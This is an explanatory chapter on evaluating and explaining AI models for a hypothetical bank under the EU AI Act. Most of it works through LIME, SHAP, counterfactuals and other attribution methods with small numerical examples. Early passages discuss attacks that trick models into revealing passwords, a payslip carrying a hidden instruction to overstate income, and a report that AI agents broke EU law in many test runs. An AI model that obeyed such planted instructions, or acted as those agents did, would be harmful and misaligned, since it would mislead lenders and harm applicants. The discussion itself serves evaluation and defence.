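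Individual benchmarks are often more informative than the averages. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.77 for resistance to cyberattacks, which is hard to act on. One of the two results in that average was 0.66 on TensorTrust, a collection of attack prompts from a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password or granting access without one. About a third of the attacks worked, and the bank can at least ask whether it could tolerate that.

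None of these scores can show that a model complies with the Act, so the title "EU AI Act Compliance Leaderboard" is an overstatement. The researchers acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about compliance until there are standards to compare the results with. They based their claim that none of the 12 models was compliant mainly on what developers had failed to disclose about training, not on low scores.

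The researchers did set something like a threshold in one place. A watermark scores zero if it wrongly flags more than 1 percent of human-written texts, because people could be falsely accused of plagiarism. This is a good model for other thresholds because it starts from a specific harm to people. A similar limit for the bank's document reader might be based on how many applicants would be denied a loan because of a misread payslip.

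Averaging is also hard to reconcile with the law. The researchers justify equal weights by noting that the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But a provider has to meet every mandatory requirement, so minimum scores, as in the AI Ethics Impact Group's model, would fit the Act better.

Another team might read the Act differently. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an index with four equally weighted dimensions, based partly on the Act and partly on European Court of Human Rights case law. The papers behind it concern political bias, the falsification of history and socially harmful requests, which have little in common with COMPL-AI's exam questions and film recommendations. A model could do well on one index and badly on the other, and the Act wouldn't determine which result mattered more.

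### Testing the model without its system

The researchers tested models in isolation because they had no access to the systems around them. Isolated tests are easy to repeat, but the bank's risks depend on the whole system. If the document reader adds a zero to an applicant's income, other software could catch the error by comparing the figure with the applicant's bank statements. The model's score would then make the system look worse than it is.

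It could also make the system look better. In COMPL-AI's attack tests, the attacker is a user typing into a chat. An attack on the bank might instead come from a payslip containing a hidden instruction to report a higher income. A model that resists the first kind of attack may not resist the second, and the damage depends on whether anyone checks the figure before the bank pays out the loan.

Aithos, a non-profit, has tried to get closer to real use by testing models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* (Mitchell, 2026) describes its ten scenarios, which are based on the GDPR and the AI Act and include human oversight. According to CX Today's *AI Models Flout EU Law in Up to 93% of Tested Scenarios*, even the best of the 12 models broke the law in 46 percent of runs. AI judges assessed the results,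 and lawyers and other experts spent more than 50 hours checking them. These tests suggest that COMPL-AI could have measured some behaviour relevant to human oversight, although a simulated workplace is not the same as the bank's own.

The bank could use COMPL-AI to shortlist models and then test those models inside its own system. It could take 500 past applications, add spelling mistakes to the letters, and count how many extracted incomes change and how many lending decisions change as a result. The number of changed decisions matters more to applicants, and the bank can't measure it by testing the language model alone.

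## Explanation methods that work on any model

The bank still has to explain individual refusals, however well it tests and documents its credit model. Model-agnostic methods do this without access to the model's internals. They change the inputs, record the predictions and summarise how the two are related, so they work on several hundred decision trees, a neural network, or a model whose supplier keeps the details secret.

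The methods can be used to answer different questions. The last column of the table below lists duties that each answer could help the bank meet, although neither the AI Act nor the GDPR prescribes a method.

| Method | Question it answers | Who could use the answer | Duty it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which features drive the prediction for applicants close to this one? | A data scientist looking for errors | Making the output interpretable (Article 13) |
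| SHAP | How much did each feature move this prediction away from the average? | The loan officer | Human oversight (Article 14) |
| Counterfactuals, such as DiCE | What would have led to a loan? | The declined applicant | Information about the logic involved (GDPR) |
| CEM | What was enough for the refusal, and what was missing? | The applicant or the complaints officer | Explaining the main elements of a decision (Article 86) |
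| Anchors | Which features nearly always lead to this decision? | The loan officer or the applicant | Articles 14 and 86 |
| Partial dependence | How does the average prediction change with one feature? | The risk department or an authority | Technical documentation (Article 11) |
| Individual conditional expectation | Does that change differ between applicants? | Someone testing for bias | Documenting discriminatory impacts (Article 11) |

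To compare the methods, suppose a credit model uses only income and debt ratio. An applicant earns 24,000 euros a year and has a debt ratio of 0.50.

| Features known | Predicted chance of repayment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.50 |
| Debt ratio | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.20 |

The model needs a value for every feature, so "unknown" here means that the bank fills in other applicants' values and averages the predictions.

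### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates a complicated model near one input with a simple one. It has four steps:

1. Describe the applicant as a row of switches, z′, one for each feature. A switch is 1 if the feature keeps the applicant's own value and 0 if another value replaces it.
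2. Flip switches at random to create, say, 5,000 variations of the applicant, and get the model's prediction f(z) for each variation z.
3. Weight each variation by its closeness to the applicant x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a measure of distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model g that uses at most K features and makes the weighted error, Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², as small as possible.

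The coefficients of g are the explanation. They depend on σ, which somebody has to choose. In the two-feature example, let *w* be the weight of a variation with one feature replaced and *w*² the weight with both replaced. If all four combinations are equally common in the sample, then

income coefficient = −0.10 − 0.10/(1 + *w*)

debt ratio coefficient = −0.20 − 0.10/(1 + *w*)

A very large σ makes *w* almost 1, which gives −0.15 and −0.25. For the same applicant and model, a smaller σ that makes *w* = 0.25 gives −0.18 and −0.28.

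LIME is most useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that was 94 percent accurate at telling messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, and the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

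Because the variations are random, LIME can give a different explanation each time it runs. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated several sources of uncertainty in it. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of LIME. The bank could fix the random seed to get the same explanation every time, but a different seed might still have produced a different main reason. *Green LIME* proposes selecting the variations with design of experiments, a branch of statistics for choosing informative measurements.

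The bank could also measure how unstable the explanations are. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) does this by running a method repeatedly and checking how much two features' scores overlap. If the scores for income and debt ratio overlap heavily, the bank shouldn't present one as more important than the other. More runs can't show the bank which σ to use, though, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes that choice as especially difficult when there are many features.

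A linear model may also imitate the original model poorly, no matter how carefully the bank samples the variations. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the variations and showing the user the result. A loan officer should see that figure next to every LIME explanation.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among players. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the gain is the difference between the model's prediction for an applicant and its average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of this idea and named their version SHAP.

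The calculation adds the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the prediction, and averages over all possible orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |
| Debt ratio first | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The two attributions add up to −0.40, which is exactly the gap between 0.60 and 0.20. In general, if there are M features and *v*(S) is the prediction when only the features in the set S are known, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

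φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [*v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values from three properties. The attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three. (The formula printed in their theorem has an error, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives an example in which its attributions add up to 1 instead of 2. The formula above is the standard one.)

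SHAP handles a case where the one-at-a-time faithfulness test described earlier failed. The applicant's chance of default was 29 percent. Either a high debt ratio or a low income was enough to add 15 points, and a recent move added 4. The Shapley values, measured against that test's reference applicant, split the 15 points equally between debt ratio and income, at 7.5 each, and the move's value is 4.

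Exact Shapley values need a prediction for every possible set of features, and 20 features already have more than a million sets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a different weighting. A variation that keeps *k* of the applicant's M features gets the weight

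(M − 1) / [C(M, *k*) × *k* × (M − *k*)]

where C(M, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from M. The weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to match the average prediction and the applicant's own. In the two-feature example, this regression again gives −0.15 and −0.25. With many features, Kernel SHAP has to sample, and it matches the exact values only in the limit of infinitely many samples, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. For decision trees, the bank can use TreeSHAP, a faster method that works from the structure of the trees.

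### Unrealistic applicants

LIME and Kernel SHAP both create applicants who may not resemble any real person. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes how Kernel SHAP replaces some of the input's values with values from a background data set, while LIME changes each feature independently. If the bank added age to its model, Kernel SHAP might create a 22-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years. Nobody like that appears in the training data, so the model's prediction for this person is close to arbitrary, but it still affects the explanation.

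The bank could instead fill in unknown features only from applicants who share the known ones. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP this way, then assumed independent features to simplify the calculation. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most common software fills in the unknown features regardless of the known ones.

Realistic filling also has a drawback, because it can assign influence to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the model uses only the debt ratio, but the applicants with an income this low are exactly those with a debt ratio this high. Learning either fact then lowers the expected prediction from 0.60 to 0.20, so each feature gets −0.20. The applicant would be told that income counted against them, even though the model doesn't use it. With independent filling, the debt ratio gets −0.40 and income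 gets zero, which describes the model better. The bank should therefore state which version it uses.

People can also manipulate such explanations so that a biased model looks harmless.

### When explanations disagree

In the two-feature example, LIME with the smaller σ gave income −0.18 and SHAP gave it −0.15, though both worked as designed. Larger conflicts are common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

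The interviewees cared less about exact scores than about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six metrics. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of features that two top-*k* lists have in common. If one list has debt ratio, income and address, and the other has debt ratio, income and age, their feature agreement is two-thirds.

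Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that they ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, possibly because that set has 20 features and COMPAS has 7. The gradient methods don't work on decision trees, so the bank would have fewer pairs to reconcile, but it would still need a rule for choosing between methods. When Krishna and colleagues surveyed practitioners, 86 percent of the responses came from people who either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

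Unless a rule specifies in advance which explanation method to use, a bank could run two and send the applicant whichever explanation reflects better on the bank. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would give the bank fewer chances to choose between conflicting explanations, but the methods could agree and still both be wrong.

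### Why attributions do not tell the applicant what to change

SHAP explains the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction, but the applicant needs to close the gap to the bank's cut-off of 0.80. The attributions of −0.15 and −0.25 could therefore be misread as advice to deal with the debt ratio first. Replacing the applicant's debt ratio with other people's would raise the prediction to 0.50 on average, a gain of 0.30 instead of 0.25. Replacing both features would raise it to 0.60, still below the cut-off.

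The sign of a feature's attribution does not reliably show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the prediction. If a model uses only income, predicts 0.50 for an applicant and averages 0.60 over everyone, income gets an attribution of −0.10, because the attributions must add up to the difference. This is true whether a slightly higher income would raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the applicant's difference from the average, so an applicant with average income would get zero for income even if a pay rise would help a great deal.

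Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference from the average prediction, and linear, meaning that a feature which doesn't interact with others gets the score it would get alone. SHAP is both. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model behaves in one of two ways near an applicant, such as rising or falling with income. Then, in the worst case,

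sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the chance of recognising one behaviour and specificity the chance of recognising the other. Tossing a coin achieves the same. The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution but behave in opposite ways near the applicant, and adjusts their predictions far away to make the totals match.

The theorem requires a feature that varies continuously, comparison data that include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and a type of model flexible enough to allow the construction. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models aren't. Decision trees' predictions change in steps, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, but the one-feature example still applies.

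A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In a simple family of models with a single feature, the attribution had the wrong sign for 25 to 50 percent of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, one of them about credit approvals, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range to see which direction raised the output. SHAP's predictions of that direction were close to guessing in almost all experiments. LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because it examines the model close to the input, but nobody could have predicted when it would.

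One response is to stop dividing credit between related features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual attributions can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, but gives a positive result for attributions to whole groups. The bank could report −0.40 for "income and debts together", which avoids an arbitrary split, though the applicant still wouldn't know what to do.

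Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model directly. For example, the bank can find out whether a higher income would help by entering one and seeing how the output changes.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For the credit model, the search is for an alternative applicant *x*′ that

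minimises D(*x*, *x*′), subject to f(*x*′) ≥ 0.80

Suppose the bank tries some changes and gets these invented predictions:

| Income | Debt ratio | Predicted chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 euros | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 30,000 euros | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 24,000 euros | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 30,000 euros | 0.30 | 0.82 |

The bank can now tell the applicant, "With an income of 30,000 euros and a debt ratio of 0.30, you would have got the loan." Anyone with access to the model can check this with a single query, which is a big advantage over an attribution. This explanation also fits the EU Court of Justice's suggestion that a company could explain to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

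The distance D contains a value judgement, because someone has to decide whether earning 6,000 euros more is a smaller change than lowering the debt ratio by 0.20. Sovrano and colleagues point out that counterfactual methods also depend on assumptions about which features can change independently. In this example, income and debt ratio can't, because the applicant pays 12,000 euros a year on debts and a raise to 30,000 euros would by itself lower the debt ratio to 0.40. The second row of the table describes someone who gets a raise and immediately takes on more debt. Useful advice for the applicant would be to earn 6,000 euros more and cut debt payments by 3,000 euros a year.

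DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations) searches for several alternatives at once. Its objective favours alternatives that change the decision, stay close to the applicant's current values, and differ from one another. One alternative might lower only the debt ratio, to 0.20, while another combines a smaller reduction with a raise, and the applicant can choose the more realistic one. The search starts at random, so different runs can give different advice to two applicants in the same position, though both suggestions may be correct.

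CEM, the contrastive explanations method, runs two searches. One finds a minimal set of features that is enough for the decision, and the other finds a minimal set of absent features whose presence would have changed it. For example, a high debt ratio might be enough for a refusal, and a guarantor might have prevented it. CEM limits the number of changes and tries to keep the alternatives realistic, but its searches are also unstable. Methods that search by following gradients also have trouble with decision trees, whose predictions change in jumps, so the bank would need a variant that tries out candidate changes instead.

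A counterfactual describes only the current model. If the bank retrains it every month, an applicant who spends a year paying off debts might be assessed by a different model and refused again. The bank could solve this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period.

### Anchors and sufficient reasons

An applicant may also want to know what was enough for the refusal. Anchors answers this with an if-then rule. A rule A qualifies as an anchor if

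P(f(*z*) = f(*x*) given that A applies to *z*) ≥ τ

where f is now the decision, *z* is a random variation of the applicant, and τ is a chosen level of precision, such as 0.95. Among the rules that qualify, the search prefers those that cover more people.

For the applicant with a 29 percent chance of default, "the debt ratio is high" is a perfect anchor, because a high debt ratio means a chance of at least 25 percent and the bank declines anyone above 20 percent. "The income is low" is also a perfect anchor, so different runs of the random search could produce different rules. Each rule gives a sufficient reason for the refusal, but the applicant can't tell from either one that the bank would still refuse them if they fixed only that problem.

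Anchors estimates precision from samples, so a rule may have exceptions that the samples missed. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, instead look for a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared this definition with exact Shapley values, so sampling errors could not affect the results. They found cases where a relevant feature had a Shapley value of zero and cases where irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones. The following table rescales a small example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, and applies it to lending. All four kinds of applicant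 are equally common.

| | Owns a home | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantor | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| No guarantor | 0.90 | 0.10 |

An applicant with a guarantor and a home gets 0.70. The guarantor alone guarantees this prediction, and owning a home makes no difference. The average prediction is 0.60, or 0.70 if only the guarantor is known and 0.80 if only the home is known. The Shapley values are therefore

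guarantor: ½ × (0.70 − 0.60) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.80) = 0

home: ½ × (0.80 − 0.60) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.70) = 0.10

The irrelevant feature receives all the attribution. The guarantor receives zero, even though dropping the guarantor is, oddly, the only change that would get this applicant a loan.

A defender of SHAP can reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. The guarantor raises the prediction in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so its average contribution is zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that people have justified Shapley values by claiming that features without influence get zero, and that it is hard to see how any interpretation could keep such scores from misleading decision-makers. The defence is mathematically sound, but a loan officer who sees "guarantor: 0" will conclude that the guarantor didn't matter, and a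 bank that uses SHAP has to prevent that misunderstanding.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to continuous models. It is less clear how often these cases occur in real models.

Létoffé and colleagues also describe a correction that develops proposals in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025). It keeps the Shapley formula but sets *v*(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. The guarantor then gets 1 and the home gets 0. For the refusal of the applicant with a 29 percent chance of default, debt ratio and income get one-half each, and the recent move gets 0 because it couldn't have caused a refusal by itself.

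Their tool, nuSHAP, often ranks features very differently from SHAP. On three data sets with boosted trees, the model type closest to the bank's, the average similarity between the two rankings was 0.05 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The choice of definition therefore matters in practice, but the differences are evidence of errors in SHAP only if guaranteeing the prediction is the right standard. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee is less certain. Unlike SHAP scores, its scores also don't show how much a feature changed the predicted chance.

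### Partial dependence and individual curves

The bank's documentation needs a description of the model's overall behaviour. To draw an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, the bank takes one applicant, changes one feature step by step, and plots the predictions. A partial dependence plot averages these curves over all *n* applicants:

ICEᵢ(*v*) = f(*v*, the other features of applicant *i*)

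PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) × Σ ICEᵢ(*v*)

For income, *v* might range from 10,000 to 100,000 euros. A risk manager could see at a glance whether the predicted chance of repayment rises with income and whether it dips anywhere it shouldn't.

A partial dependence plot can hide opposite effects because it shows only the average. Suppose that increasing time at the current address from one year to ten raises the prediction from 0.70 to 0.80 for half the applicants and lowers it from 0.80 to 0.70 for the other half. The plot is flat at 0.75, and a regulator who saw only this plot might conclude that the model ignores the feature. The ICE curves would show the two groups, and the bank could then check whether they differ in age or immigration status. With thousands of applicants the curves become unreadable, so the bank would have to plot a sample or draw each group separately. Both methods also create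 unrealistic applicants, because they change one feature and leave the others fixed.

The bank might also rank the features for the whole model by averaging the size of their SHAP values. These rankings can change when the bank retrains the model, even on the same data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe a credit model in which income and debt ratio are strongly correlated. Over 20 retrainings with different random seeds, each of the two features can rank first about half the time. Rankings were unstable in 68 percent of the 77 public data sets they surveyed.

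A proof checked with the proof assistant Lean shows that no ranking can always reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order when some features are so correlated that they carry nearly the same information. Equally good models can rely on any one of these features, so a ranking that follows the model has to change with it. But if debt ratio predicts repayment much better than income does, debt ratio will usually stay at the top of the ranking.

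Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each feature's SHAP importance score over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features' averages are too close to separate. They found that this reduces reversals to below 1 percent. The rule is sensible for technical documentation but doesn't suit a refusal letter, because a single model produced the refusal, and that model may have relied mainly on income even if income ties with another feature in the average.

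## Explanation methods built for particular kinds of model

Kernel SHAP has to approximate because it can only send inputs to a model and record the outputs. Methods with access to the model's internals can use the splits in decision trees, the gradients of a neural network or the activity of single neurons. This access mostly makes explanations faster and more exact. With language models, it can also reveal intermediate steps that never appear in the output.

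### Exact Shapley values for decision trees

Take a tree with two questions. The first is whether the debt ratio is below 0.4, and the tree predicts 0.80 for the half of past borrowers who met this condition. For the others, the second question is whether income is above 30,000 euros. The tree predicts 0.60 for the half of them who met that condition and 0.20 for the rest.

The applicant with an income of 24,000 euros and a debt ratio of 0.50 gets 0.20. To treat a feature as unknown, the method in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) follows both branches of any question about it, weighted by the share of training examples that took each branch. The tree's three end points, or leaves, then receive these weights:

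| Leaf | Nothing known | Income known | Debt ratio known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt ratio (0.80) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| High debt ratio, higher income (0.60) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| High debt ratio, low income (0.20) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Weighted prediction | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The bottom row is the same as in the earlier two-feature example, so the Shapley values are again −0.15 for income and −0.25 for the debt ratio.

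Calculating every column separately soon becomes too slow. The number of steps grows with T × L × M × 2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and M the number of features. With 300 trees, 32 leaves and 20 features, that is about 200 billion steps for one applicant.

TreeSHAP gets the same values in a single pass through each tree. A leaf's weight depends only on the features along the path to it, so in a tree five questions deep, no leaf involves more than five features. The Shapley formula treats all sets of the same size alike, so the algorithm can keep one running total per set size instead of listing the sets. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes one operation that adds a feature to these totals on the way down the tree and another that removes it to isolate its contribution at the leaf. The running time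 grows with T × L × D², where D is the depth, or about 240,000 steps in the example. Adding up the results for all the trees gives the values for the whole model. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) makes the running time linear in D by rewriting the calculation in terms of polynomials.

These values are exact only for one definition of "unknown". A second version of TreeSHAP fills in unknown features from a reference data set without taking the known ones into account, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two versions differ when features are correlated. Suppose that half of the borrowers with a high debt ratio have a low income, but only a tenth of the others do, so 30 percent of all borrowers have a low income. For a borrower known only to have a high debt ratio, the first version uses a 50 percent chance of a low income and the second uses 30 percent. Switching to the second version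 raises the 0.40 in the table to 0.48 and changes the attributions to −0.19 for income and −0.21 for the debt ratio, which is still the main reason, but only narrowly.

The bank also has to check the units of the TreeSHAP values. Many boosted models add up their trees' outputs in log-odds, a rescaled form of probability, so the default TreeSHAP values are in log-odds too. A loan officer who reads them as percentage points will misjudge how much each feature mattered.

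### Integrated Gradients

Neural networks, unlike decision trees, have useful gradients. A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer using weights learned in training. Suppose the bank uses one to estimate the chance that a scanned payslip is forged. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the estimate changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. A gradient map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

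Gradient maps can miss obvious evidence. For example, the network might measure two signs of forgery in a payslip, a mismatched font and an altered total, each from 0 to 1, and estimate the probability of forgery as their sum, capped at 1. If both signs are at 1, a slight change in either leaves the estimate at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the map is blank even though the estimated probability of forgery is 1.

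*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients to deal with this problem. The method adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral input, the baseline *x*′, to the actual input *x*. The attribution of feature *i* is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

If both signs of forgery are 0 in the baseline, the estimate rises along the first half of the line and stays flat along the second. Each gradient is 1 and then 0, so each sign gets 0.5. The two attributions add up to the difference between the network's estimates for the payslip and the baseline. This property is the completeness axiom:

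Σ IGᵢ(*x*) = f(*x*) − f(*x*′)

Completeness is useful for checking the calculation. Software approximates the integral with a sum over perhaps 50 points, and if the attributions miss the total by a wide margin, the sum needs more points. But completeness doesn't show what would change the result. The impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers Integrated Gradients as well as SHAP.

The choice of baseline matters even more for payslips than for photographs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image as a possible baseline. A pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero attribution, because the first factor in the formula is zero. With a black baseline, the black digits on a payslip would therefore get no attribution, and all of it would go to the white paper. The bank should use a blank white page as the baseline instead.

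*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes another of the method's axioms, implementation invariance, which means that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions. Someone without access to a network's internals could therefore approximate the same attributions by slightly changing each pixel in turn and observing the output. For a scan with a million pixels and 50 points, that would take about 50 million queries, so access to the gradients saves a great deal of time but doesn't change the explanation.

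### Grad-CAM and the randomisation test

Maps of single pixels are often speckled and hard to read. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives a smoother picture by using a late layer of a convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image recognition. That layer contains grids, Aᵏ, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern appears. If *y* is the network's score for "forged", then

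αₖ = average of ∂*y*/∂Aᵏ over all cells of the grid

map = max(0, Σ αₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose the grid for odd fonts has a weight αₖ of 0.5 and the grid for company logos has a weight of −0.2. A cell with values of 0.8 and 0.1 on the two grids gets 0.38. A cell with 0.1 and 0.9 gets −0.13, which the formula changes to zero. The software then stretches the map over the scan. A seven-by-seven grid can direct an investigator to the corner of the page with the altered total, but not to the altered digit. Because negative values become zero, the map also leaves out any evidence that the payslip is genuine.

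Heatmaps can look convincing even if they have little to do with the model. An edge detector, for example, would trace the digits on a payslip without using the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests for this problem. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once, cumulatively from the last layer backwards, or one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. The second compares maps from the trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

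*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found a flaw in two popular methods, which did not depend on the model's parameters. The first, guided backpropagation, discards negative signals while tracing gradients back through the network. The second, Guided Grad-CAM, combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

Later work supported part of this result and qualified the rest. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to highlight that object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient map both passed this version. The poor result in 2018 therefore depended partly on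 the images and the task.

Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image model designed to be interpretable, and takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. Low similarity isn't enough to show this, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. The two-object test would suit the bank better. The bank could alter one figure on each of 200 genuine payslips and, for those the network flags, count how often the map highlights the altered figure.

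### Models that people can read

Instead of explaining a black box, the bank could use a model that needs no separate explanation. One option is a short list of rules. Another is an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(years at address)

A loan officer can read the applicant's points off three graphs, and those points are the whole calculation.

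Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that if an explanation always agreed with the black box, the bank could use the explanation instead, and that if it agrees only 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten. This argument works better against LIME, which approximates the model, than against TreeSHAP, which summarises it exactly. But an exact summary can also mislead, as when SHAP assigned the guarantor a value of zero even though the guarantor had determined the prediction.

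Rudin also argues that black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models when the data consist of meaningful features, as loan applications do. For example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to explain black-box models of loan repayment. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an additive model that anyone could read, and it was about as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with.

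In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths among pneumonia patients using an additive model with some terms for pairs of features. The model gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent for a random forest, a black box made of many decision trees. In the additive model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, probably because hospitals gave asthma patients more intensive care. A doctor could see this dangerous pattern on a graph and remove it. A black box trained on the same records might have learned the same pattern, but nobody could have found it just by reading the model.

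The best evidence on the other side also comes from lending. Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit data sets, and several, including random forests, were significantly more accurate than logistic regression, the traditional credit model. However, logistic regression can fit only a straight-line effect for each feature. Additive models that fit curves can close part of the accuracy gap, and adding terms for pairs of features can close more.

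The bank's earlier rule shows what pair terms add. The chance of default was 10 percent, or 25 percent if the applicant had a high debt ratio, a low income or both. If all four combinations are equally common, the closest additive model predicts 13.75 percent for neither problem, 21.25 percent for one and 28.75 percent for both. The decisions stay the same, because the bank declines anyone above 20 percent. Every prediction is off by 3.75 points, however, so the model would fail the bank's 3-point limit on calibration gaps. Adding one pair term for income and debt ratio makes the model exact. But with 20 features there are 190 possible pairs, and a model that uses most of them is barely readable.

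Rudin acknowledges that good interpretable models can be hard to compute and may need more expert input, and that companies profit from keeping models secret. Being able to read a model also doesn't ensure good oversight. In experiments on apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people could predict the output of a simple, visible model more easily but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information.

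For the bank's tabular data, Rudin still has the better argument. Her more modest proposal is that anyone introducing a black box should report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. The bank could include this comparison in its technical documentation. If the difference in accuracy were as small as in the FICO contest, a model with hundreds of trees would be hard to justify.

### Circuits and neurons in language models

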